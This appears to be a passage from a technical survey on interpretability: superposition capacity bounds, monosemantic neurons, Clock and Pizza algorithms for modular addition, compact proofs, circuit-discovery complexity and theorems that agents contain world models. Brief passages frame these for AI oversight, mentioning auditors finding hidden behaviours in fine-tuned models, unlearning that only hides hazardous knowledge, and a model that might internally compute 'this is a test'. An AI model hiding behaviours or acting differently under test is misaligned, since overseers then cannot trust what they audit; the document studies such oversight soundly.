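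In interpretability research, a *feature* is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a bridge. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated features. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded from such *polysemantic* neurons that researchers needed to study other units. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and each neuron helps represent several of them.

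### Storing features and computing new ones

One number can store two features. Let each feature be 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and store the first minus the second. A positive value means the first is active, and a negative value means the second is. The only error comes when both are active, because the difference is zero and both look absent. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the choice of readout matters, since the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance.

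A network can store many features in few neurons if only a few features are active at a time. There are about 2^178 ways to choose ten features out of a million, so recording the choice takes 178 bits, which fit in twelve 16-bit numbers. A code that gives each feature its own linear readout needs more neurons. But for a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as the logarithm of the total number of features, so *n* neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with *n*.

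Computing means producing features that the input did not already contain. A layer might compute the AND of "mentions a bridge" and "mentions San Francisco", a new feature that is active only if both are. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing *m* such ANDs in parallel takes at least of order *m* log *m* parameters and √(*m* log *m*) neurons, so *n* neurons can compute at most of order *n*²/log *n* features.

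### Counting the settings of the weights

Suppose a network's weights take up *B* bits in total. They have at most 2^*B* settings, and each setting makes the network compute one function. An architecture that can compute any of *N* different functions, given the right weights, therefore needs at least log2 *N* bits of weights.

Adler and Shavit fix *m* pairs of input features and require the architecture to be able to output their ANDs in any order. There are *m*! orders, so the weights need at least log2(*m*!) bits, or about *m* log2 *m* − 1.44*m*. For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. The bound holds for any activation function and any wiring.

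Specifying which pairs to combine can take as many bits as specifying the order of the outputs. A million input features form about 500 billion pairs, and specifying a million of those pairs takes about 20 million bits.

The bound also covers networks that make mistakes. If a network may be wrong on 10% of test inputs, Adler and Shavit keep only a set of orders in which any two disagree on more than 20% of the inputs. An observer can then identify the intended order as the one closest to the network's answers. At least (0.8*m*)! orders remain, and specifying one of them still requires 14.5 million bits for a million ANDs. Each test input activates exactly one of the *m* pairs. If test inputs were drawn from all pairs of features, most would make every listed AND false, and a network that always outputs zeros would pass.

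To get from bits to neurons, Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of layers, each with an *n* × *n* weight matrix, and a fixed number of bits per weight. The total number of bits then grows as *n*², which gives the limit of order *n*²/log *n*. For *n* = 10,000, *n*²/log2 *n* is about 7.5 million, up to a constant factor.

The counting argument gives the constant. One matrix with one bit per weight holds 100 million bits, so the network can compute at most 4.8 million ANDs. Two matrices with 16 bits per weight hold 3.2 billion bits, which raises the limit to about 126 million.

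### A network that comes close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes *m* ANDs with of order √*m* log *m* neurons. If no input feature takes part in too many ANDs, it works as follows:

1. Each AND gets its own random set of about log *m* neurons, called a channel.
2. The weights send both of its inputs to every neuron in the channel, and each active input adds 1.
3. Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which leaves 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is.
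4. The next layer averages over each channel and sets small results to zero.

The last step is necessary because channels overlap. Suppose "bridge" and "Paris" are active but belong to different ANDs whose channels share a neuron. That neuron receives an input of 2 and fires, although neither AND is true. The other neurons in each channel do not fire, so the average is low and the threshold removes the error. This clean-up allows any number of such layers to be stacked. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this method with an earlier one by Hänni and colleagues, which works with approximate values and handles circuits of width about *n*^(3/2), or a million for *n* = 10,000.

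Ignoring constants, the lower bound for computing a million ANDs is 4,500 neurons, and the construction uses 20,000. This close match assumes that at most two input features are active at once. Allowing *v* active features multiplies the number of neurons by about *v*2^*v* log *m*. For ten active features and a million ANDs, that factor is about 200,000, so the network would need far more neurons than it has features to compute.

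Small networks learn such channels in training, as Adler and Shavit report from later work, but this doesn't establish whether large language models use them.

### Two certificates and what they leave open

If a layer computes more features than it has neurons, and each feature depends on at least one neuron, then some neuron must contribute to two or more features. This follows from the pigeonhole principle alone, but it is a weak conclusion. The features that share a neuron may be closely related, as when a neuron that detects cars contributes to both "red car" and "parked car". The argument also doesn't determine how the features are encoded. Twenty neurons that are each on or off can form over a million patterns, so a network could in principle give each feature its own pattern, with every neuron contributing to every feature.

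A second certificate would show that a network is too small for what someone claims it computes. Suppose a developer says that a network with two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of 16-bit weights computes two million listed ANDs in a stated order. The weights hold 32 million bits, but specifying one of the possible orders takes 39 million, so for almost all orders, no setting of the weights would work.

The theorem concerns everything an architecture can be trained to do, and Adler and Shavit state that it gives no bound for any particular function. The developer's particular order could therefore be an exception. A tester can almost certainly avoid an exception by drawing the order at random after the developer has fixed the architecture, because the chance that any weights fit it is then at most about 2^(−7,000,000). This method doesn't carry over to a real language model, because its features aren't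 drawn at random.

Some fixed tasks take far fewer neurons than the bound for arbitrary ones. Shi and colleagues describe a network by Hänni and colleagues that makes the ANDs of all pairs of *d* features readable. Its width is of order √*d*, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the bound for that many arbitrary ANDs is at least of order *d*. There is only one set of all pairs, so the weights do not have to record which pairs to combine. But the logarithmic factors can be enormous. In a version whose inputs are not in superposition, the width grows as (log *d*)^8, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

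The result also depends on what counts as part of the network. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, count only the width of the stored vector and give each AND a separate readout unit. By their formulas, if 100 out of a million features are active, a vector of roughly 20,000 to 30,000 numbers is enough to read all 500 billion pairwise ANDs. The exact width depends on the readout thresholds and the error limit. Adler and Shavit would count those 500 billion readout units as neurons.

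### The difficulty of counting features

Both certificates start from a number of features, and we have no established way to get that number from a model's behaviour. The networks in the theorem output all *m* features at once, whereas a language model answers the question in its prompt. If it answers a million different yes-or-no questions, it may run a different computation for each, so no single layer has to compute a million features. If the answers are random, the weights must store at least a million bits, but even a small language model can store far more than that.

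A language model's final output is an exception. Gemma 3 1B scores 262,144 possible tokens from a vector of 1,152 numbers. If we treat each token as a feature, there are more features than dimensions, so their readout directions cannot all be perpendicular. This follows from the model's design and doesn't tell us how many features the earlier layers compute.

Researchers can miscount the features a network computes even when they choose those features themselves. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a 50-neuron network that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. In 2025, Braun and colleagues found that it had a lower error than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, and inferred that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the target outputs also contained a slight mixture of the inputs. When they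 removed this mixture, the network's advantage disappeared.

A third group then trained a network on the corrected task. When trained to minimize squared error, the network handled half the inputs and dropped the rest. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, it spread each input over five to seven neurons, and each neuron was used for ten to twelve inputs. The researchers confirmed this code by transplanting activity patterns between inputs, which requires access to the network's internals.

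Counting features by examining a network's internals has problems too. Researchers at Anthropic extracted about twelve million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, and thought it likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of the full set. Their tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, learns a large set of directions and reconstructs a network's internal values from a few of them at a time. It can split one feature into several, which inflates the count. Probing can also overcount, because it can detect features whether or not later layers use them. Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random networks make all pairwise ANDs readable in this way.

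### Neurons with one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He also trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons of smaller models covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated ones.

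Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what counts as one job. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) announced a test of the 90% figure but had not yet run it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also supports the general picture. Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The prompts are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

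Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much models depend on weak activations, which are harder to interpret. In a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".

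inneratom-ai found that, at the same limit on the loss, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. For Gemma 3, the number per token rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. An overseer of a large model would therefore have a great many neurons to read, even if each one is readable.

These findings are consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit on the number of features. A layer with 10,000 neurons and one feature per neuron is far below a limit in the millions. But the findings are evidence against the assumption that trained networks operate near the limit by packing unrelated features together. In Adler and Shavit's construction, 10,000 neurons would compute about 300,000 ANDs, and each neuron would take part in about 550 of them, ignoring constants. If the ANDs were arbitrary, each neuron would look like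 a random mixture, but Cammarata reports hardly any neurons like that.

A network with readable neurons may still compute more features than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. A neuron for bridges could help with thousands of facts about them. If each fact counts as a feature, then by the pigeonhole argument features may well have to share neurons, but that sharing need not make the neurons hard to understand.

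A network can have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, every layer has 3,072 neurons but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so the neurons' vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if each neuron responds to only one feature. Conversely, a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues explain that if a network stores two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to its two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere with each other.

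For oversight, the number of features matters less than what people can do with the neurons they understand. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and provided evidence that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge only hid it.

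## Modular addition and its several algorithms

People who can read every neuron in a network may still disagree about which algorithm it runs. The best-studied example is *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. The network receives two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1 and must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. Most of the networks below use *p* = 59, which gives only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so a tester can check them all.

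### The Clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two algorithms for this task. Nanda and colleagues had already found the first, the *Clock*, by studying the weights of a small transformer. It places the number *t* on a circle at an angle of *t* × 360°/*p* and stores the point's two coordinates, the cosine and sine of that angle. With *p* = 12, the number 10 sits at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90°, or (0, 1). Multiplying coordinates adds the angles:

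- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. The network gives each candidate answer *c* a score equal to the cosine of the angle between *c* and this point, so the right answer scores 1 and all others score less. Attention can do the multiplication because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input.

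### The Pizza

The *Pizza* algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues discovered, starts from the same circle but averages the two points. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The average of 0 and 1 also lies at 15°. The average of 5 and 8 lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but in the opposite direction. The averages of all pairs that add up to 1 fall on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The network must determine which line the average is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

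Doubling the angle gives the same answer for both directions along a line, since 15° and 195° both become 30°. Absolute values can approximate this doubling, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. For 10 and 3, this gives the point (0.18, 0.09), at about 27°, and the nearest number is 1. A network can compute |*x*| as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so it doesn't need to multiply one input by the other. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this step.

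The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the Pizza's scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by |cos(*θ*/2)|, where *θ* is the angle between the two inputs. With *p* = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the scores for the worst pairs are about 1/38 the size of those for two equal numbers.

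### Which algorithm a network learns

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers. The one with ordinary attention matched the Clock, and the one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value matched the Pizza. In the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed learned and fixed attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to use the Clock, while those with mostly fixed attention tended to use the Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the Clock. The researchers suggest that greater width helps the feed-forward part more than it helps attention. Networks near the boundary may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

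Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles. Some of the rest arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study.

Networks that used circles usually combined several, with the numbers in a different order on each. On circle *k*, the number *t* sits at *k* times its angle on circle 1. With *p* = 59, the Clock's score on a single circle is only 0.6% higher for the right answer than for the answers next to it on that circle, which leaves little room for error. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network relied mainly on circles 3, 17 and 44. If we add the Clock's scores on those three circles, the right answer gets 3 and no wrong answer gets more than 1.94.

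Combining circles also helps with opposite numbers, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly. It answered 91.4% correctly with three circles and 100% with six. The Clock network needed only three circles to answer every question correctly.

### Why a lower bound cannot choose between them

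An ordinary transformer can run either algorithm, because it can make its attention uniform by setting every query vector to zero. Anything that must be true of every transformer that adds modulo 59 must therefore be true of both the Clock and the Pizza. For example, if the network gives its answer at the position of *b*, attention must bring at least log2 59, or about 5.9, bits about *a* to that position, as it does in both algorithms, because for any fixed *b* the 59 possible values of *a* require 59 different answers.

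A lower bound would identify one algorithm only if every alternative needed more resources than the network has. For example, a recurrent network that computes parity with exactly one bit of state has to use one state for "even" and the other for "odd", although the bound doesn't determine which state is which or how the network computes each new state. But trained networks usually have far more capacity than they need, as the 100-unit parity network did.

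Modular addition fails the condition badly, because the method taught in school needs a smaller network than either circular algorithm. A network can store each number as itself, add the two, and subtract 59 if the sum *s* is 59 or more. To do this, it subtracts 59 times ReLU(*s* − 58) − ReLU(*s* − 59), which is 0 for sums up to 58 and 1 for larger ones. It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score *rc* − *c*²/2, where *r* is the result of the subtraction, and the score is highest at *c* = *r*. This takes four neurons, including one that supplies a constant. Any network large enough for the Clock or the Pizza is likely to have room for this method, so no bound on the network's size could prove that it uses a circle.

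What training favours is a separate matter, as it was for the two scan algorithms for permutations.

### One abstract scheme

One reply is that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after dividing a number by 7 and by 13 determine that number modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only one number belongs to both groups.

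Exact groups of this kind do not exist for a prime such as 59, because it has no smaller factors except 1. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate groups instead. On each circle, a neuron is active for numbers that lie close together, and the groups from several circles overlap only around the right answer. They proved that the number of circles needed for a clear margin grows only as the logarithm of *p*. By their formula, five random circles are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads by at least a tenth of the maximum score when *p* = 59, and eight are enough when *p* = 3,481. In networks with one to four layers, they replaced neurons with fitted sine waves, in many cases without losing accuracy.

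In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the disc that the Pizza's averages make. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and concluded that the pure Clock does not occur naturally. But the networks with learned attention still differed clearly, on average, from those with fixed attention on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the two inputs affect the scores, though the groups overlapped. In the networks with learned attention, a few neurons also responded to a term that depends directly on *a* + *b*, as in the Clock.

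An overseer who knew only this common scheme would know to look for circles in a new network of this kind, and roughly how many to expect. They could not predict which questions the network would get wrong if someone compressed it or added noise, so they would not know which pairs to test. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their two networks to one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

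The scheme is an empirical finding about trained networks, and correct addition does not require it. The four-neuron network adds correctly without any circles. McCracken and colleagues note that even a single circle can work, but that networks rarely learn such solutions because the margins are so small.

### Many explanations of one network

Different networks can do the same task in different ways, as with the Clock and the Pizza. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the further problem that one network can have many explanations that all pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to search almost exhaustively.

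They tried two common strategies. In the first, they looked for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then assigned a logical operation to each of its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 interpretations that matched its neurons' values, or over 45,000 explanations in total.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be written as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", and Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas of limited depth. To test a formula, they changed one of its intermediate values, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the formula and the network still gave the same output. They tested only two of the 56 formulas, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places in the network.

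The median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out, might also eliminate many of them. Méloux and colleagues add that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. But some of the explanations contradict each other about the network's intermediate computations. An overseer with full access to the weights could therefore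 find one explanation in which a model computes "this is a test" and another in which it never does.

### Proofs that read the weights

A *compact proof* avoids this problem by using an explanation of a network to prove something about its behaviour. It pairs a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a proof that the network's true accuracy is never below that number. A poor explanation gives a low number but never a false guarantee, and two different explanations can both give valid guarantees. A compact proof therefore infers behaviour from the network's internals, while a lower-bound certificate does the reverse.

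*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no feed-forward part. Each had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

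| Proof in Gross and colleagues | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace some interactions with their worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof treats the network as a black box. The second uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average, so if the network is right on all the simpler inputs made from a list's largest number, its last number and one other, it is also right on the full list. For lists of five numbers instead of four, the first proof would take about 80 times as many operations and the second only about 1.6 times as many.

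The third proof relies on how attention grows with a number's size, which allows one worst-case assumption to cover all sufficiently small numbers. It is shorter still, but its guarantee could be far below the network's actual performance. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees and required more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation matched the weights more closely.

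The main obstacle is small errors that the explanation does not account for. In a real network these errors mostly don't accumulate, but a proof must allow for them combining in the worst possible way unless someone can show why they don't. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the attention matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem would probably be worse in a network with many layers.

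Later work has extended compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that multiply permutations of four or five objects. Its explanation gave shorter proofs and stronger guarantees than earlier explanations did, which is evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the feed-forward part of their network produces the Clock's scores, and that Zhong and colleagues had described it only by listing every input. It explains this part as a form of numerical integration. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people still write the proofs by hand. AI systems that prove theorems could help, but they would still have to find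 out why the errors don't accumulate.

An auditor who has the weights can tell a Clock network from a Pizza network and can guarantee accuracy on untested inputs. But the auditor needs the developer's permission and must analyze each network separately, whereas a lower bound covers a whole architecture.

### The cost of finding a circuit

An auditor who has the weights must still find the relevant circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how hard this is for feed-forward networks. In one version of the problem, the auditor is given a network, one input and a number *u*, and must find at most *u* neurons that alone produce the same output as the full network on that input. This problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a proposed circuit is easy to check, but no method can find one quickly for every network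 unless P = NP.

Finding a small circuit that works for every input is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input. Both versions stay hard in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximate solution under standard assumptions. Counting the circuits is hard too, so an auditor who finds one usually can't tell how many others exist.

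A weaker goal, finding a working circuit with at least one neuron known to be necessary, is easy to reach. Suppose an auditor switches off the neurons one by one in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a point in about log2 *n* runs for *n* neurons, or 20 runs for a million. The neurons still on just before that point form a working circuit, and the next one to be switched off is necessary to it. But the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods in effect solve this easier problem, which would explain why their circuits are often larger than necessary or work only on the inputs tested.

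These hardness results are worst-case bounds on the auditor's work, so they do not show that circuits in trained networks are hard to find. An auditor can also translate the single-input version into a logical satisfiability problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether trained weights have structure that makes the search easier.

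## Whether capable agents must contain a model of the world

An auditor who cannot work out a network's mechanism from its weights may still be able to recover some of the network's contents from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide range of multi-step goals, the probability that each action leads to each result can be estimated from the agent's choices, within a stated error.

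### Goals, depth and failure rate

The agent acts in a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. In state *s*, action *a* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *p*. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Its *policy* picks the next action based on the goal and the history so far. The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action given the same goal and history.

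A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and completing any one of them counts as success. The *goal depth* *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent's success rate can fall below that of the best possible policy, as a fraction of the best policy's rate. If the best policy reaches a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 54% of the time. The same δ must hold for every goal of depth up to *n*.

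Under these conditions, a tester who sees only the agent's choices can compute an estimate of each *p* whose error is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this maximum error for *p* = 0.3.

| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

Increasing the depth of the goals a hundredfold reduces the error tenfold. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best policy's chance of success must contain accurate information about the world if it maintains that ratio on very deep goals.

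### Recovering one probability

Suppose a robot can push a stuck door, and each push opens it with probability *p* = 0.3, which the tester doesn't know. The tester gives the robot an either-or goal: press the left button and then open the door at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press the right button and then open it more than *k* times. The buttons only commit the robot to one of the two options. There is no deadline, so the robot can always get back to the door for another push, and its chance of success with either option depends only on *p* and *k*.

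| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The tester raises *k* from zero and watches for the robot to switch from right to left. The best policy switches at *k* = 3, so the tester estimates *p* as 3/10. If the robot is optimal, a switch at *k* = 3 means *p* is between about 0.26 and 0.36. The tester needs only the robot's first action for each *k*, and a binary search finds the switch in four questions. The tester can get the whole table of probabilities by repeating this for every state, action and result.

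An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.4, it could already press left at *k* = 2, because a 38% chance is more than 60% of a 62% chance. It could not do so at *k* = 1. More attempts narrow this margin. In 5,000 pushes, the door opens about 1,500 times, and more than 1,700 openings would be over six standard deviations above that. A robot that bet on more than 1,700 would almost always fail, and even δ = 0.9 doesn't allow such a high failure rate. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, getting back to the door and getting the required result, so ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21.

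Rare events are an exception. With 50 attempts, an optimal agent makes the same choices for every probability from zero to about 1.4%, because the event will probably not happen at all. An overseer therefore cannot conclude that a capable agent has learned how likely a rare accident is.

### Tests on a small random world

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with 500 steps and a goal depth of 10, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and a goal depth of 200 or more.

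Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any agent. The mean error still fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the average failure rate was at most 4%.

However, these agents planned with an explicit model built from their training steps, so the experiment could not show that capable agents need one. It tested whether the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, and the procedure apparently did so with little loss. In ten thousand steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error of the recovered model.

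### Contents instead of resources

This theorem covers every agent that meets the performance condition, whatever its architecture, unlike the width and depth bounds. An auditor can therefore apply it without knowing whether the agent loops. Not knowing this was the obstacle with GPT-6 Astra.

The theorem also yields the information itself, whereas the entropy bound yields only a number of bits. The theorem's proof is *constructive*, meaning it contains the procedure for recovering the probabilities.

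This also implies a lower bound on size. Suppose a world has 1,000 levers, each of which works with one of ten probabilities (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95). At depth 225 and δ = 0.1, the error is below 0.05, so the agent's choices identify the probability for every lever. There are 10^1000 such worlds, so an architecture that training can fit to any of them must be able to store at least 3,300 bits.

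An agent with a single goal needs much less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a policy that is optimal for one reward function. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, learning this policy gives an observer exactly log2(number of actions) bits for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits about a world with 1,900 independent probabilities. Every possible policy is optimal in an equal share of worlds, so learning which one is optimal means learning one choice out of five for each state.

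Even a complete table of probabilities does not answer some causal questions. It may show that half of patients recover with a drug and half without it, but not whether the same patients would recover either way. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that recovering the table exactly does not in general settle such questions.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

Commercial language models usually pick their outputs at random from a probability distribution, so a theorem about deterministic policies does not cover them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to randomised agents. The tester now looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to press left than right. For *m* attempts, the error is at most

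√( 2*p*(1 − *p*)*L* / *m* ) + 2*L*/(3*m*) + 1/*m*, where *L* = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For *p* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that chooses a button by tossing a coin has at least half the best possible chance of success on every either-or goal, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

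Cifuentes also covered agents that see only part of the world, but this result is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true states, which the agent may never see, so it can reach a goal without knowing it. And because there is no deadline, wandering at random is an optimal way to get back to the right state. The agent needs information about the world only for its first action, when it chooses the option more likely to succeed. If the goals referred to what the agent sees, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would need no information about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

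Nayebi used bets on future observations instead. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but some event has a probability of at least 75% after one and at most 25% after the other. As with recurrent networks, an agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, and its failure rate on the two bets averages at least one third. An agent with a lower average must therefore have different memories after the two histories, even if it is randomised. This result does not recover the hidden workings of the world, because different workings can produce the same observations.

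A third extension, by Cifuentes, reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. In the original proof, "at most 15 openings in 50 pushes" counts as a choice among trillions of sequences. Cifuentes needs only goals with two sequences, such as opening the door on the first push or failing on each of the first *s* pushes. At *p* = 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). If the agent chooses the failures when *s* = 3 and the opening when *s* = 4, that switch places *p* between 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic agents with δ below one half, the error shrinks as (log *n*)/*n*.

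### Whether information in a policy is a model

The main objection to the title *General agents contain world models* is that a tester may be able to compute a model from an agent's choices even if the agent neither represents nor uses one. The agent only chooses left or right for each question, and the tester computes probabilities from those choices.

Richens and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the theorem proves the policy encodes a model but does not prove the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. But the information must be somewhere inside the agent, because its internal values determine its choices. Even an agent that only looked up its answers would have a model in their sense, which is any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities. Its table would list the switching point for every state, action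 and result. Dividing each entry by the number of attempts gives the transition probabilities, which are enough to simulate the world and plan in it.

This reply shows that the information is present, but not that it guides the agent's behaviour in general. By Cifuentes's argument about hidden states, an agent with such a table could press the correct button, then wander at random without ever planning a route, and still do as well as possible on every goal the proof uses. The theorem's premise covers a much wider set of goals, many of which this agent would fail, but the proof doesn't use those goals. To show that an agent relies on a model when it plans, researchers would need patching experiments like those on shuffled lists.

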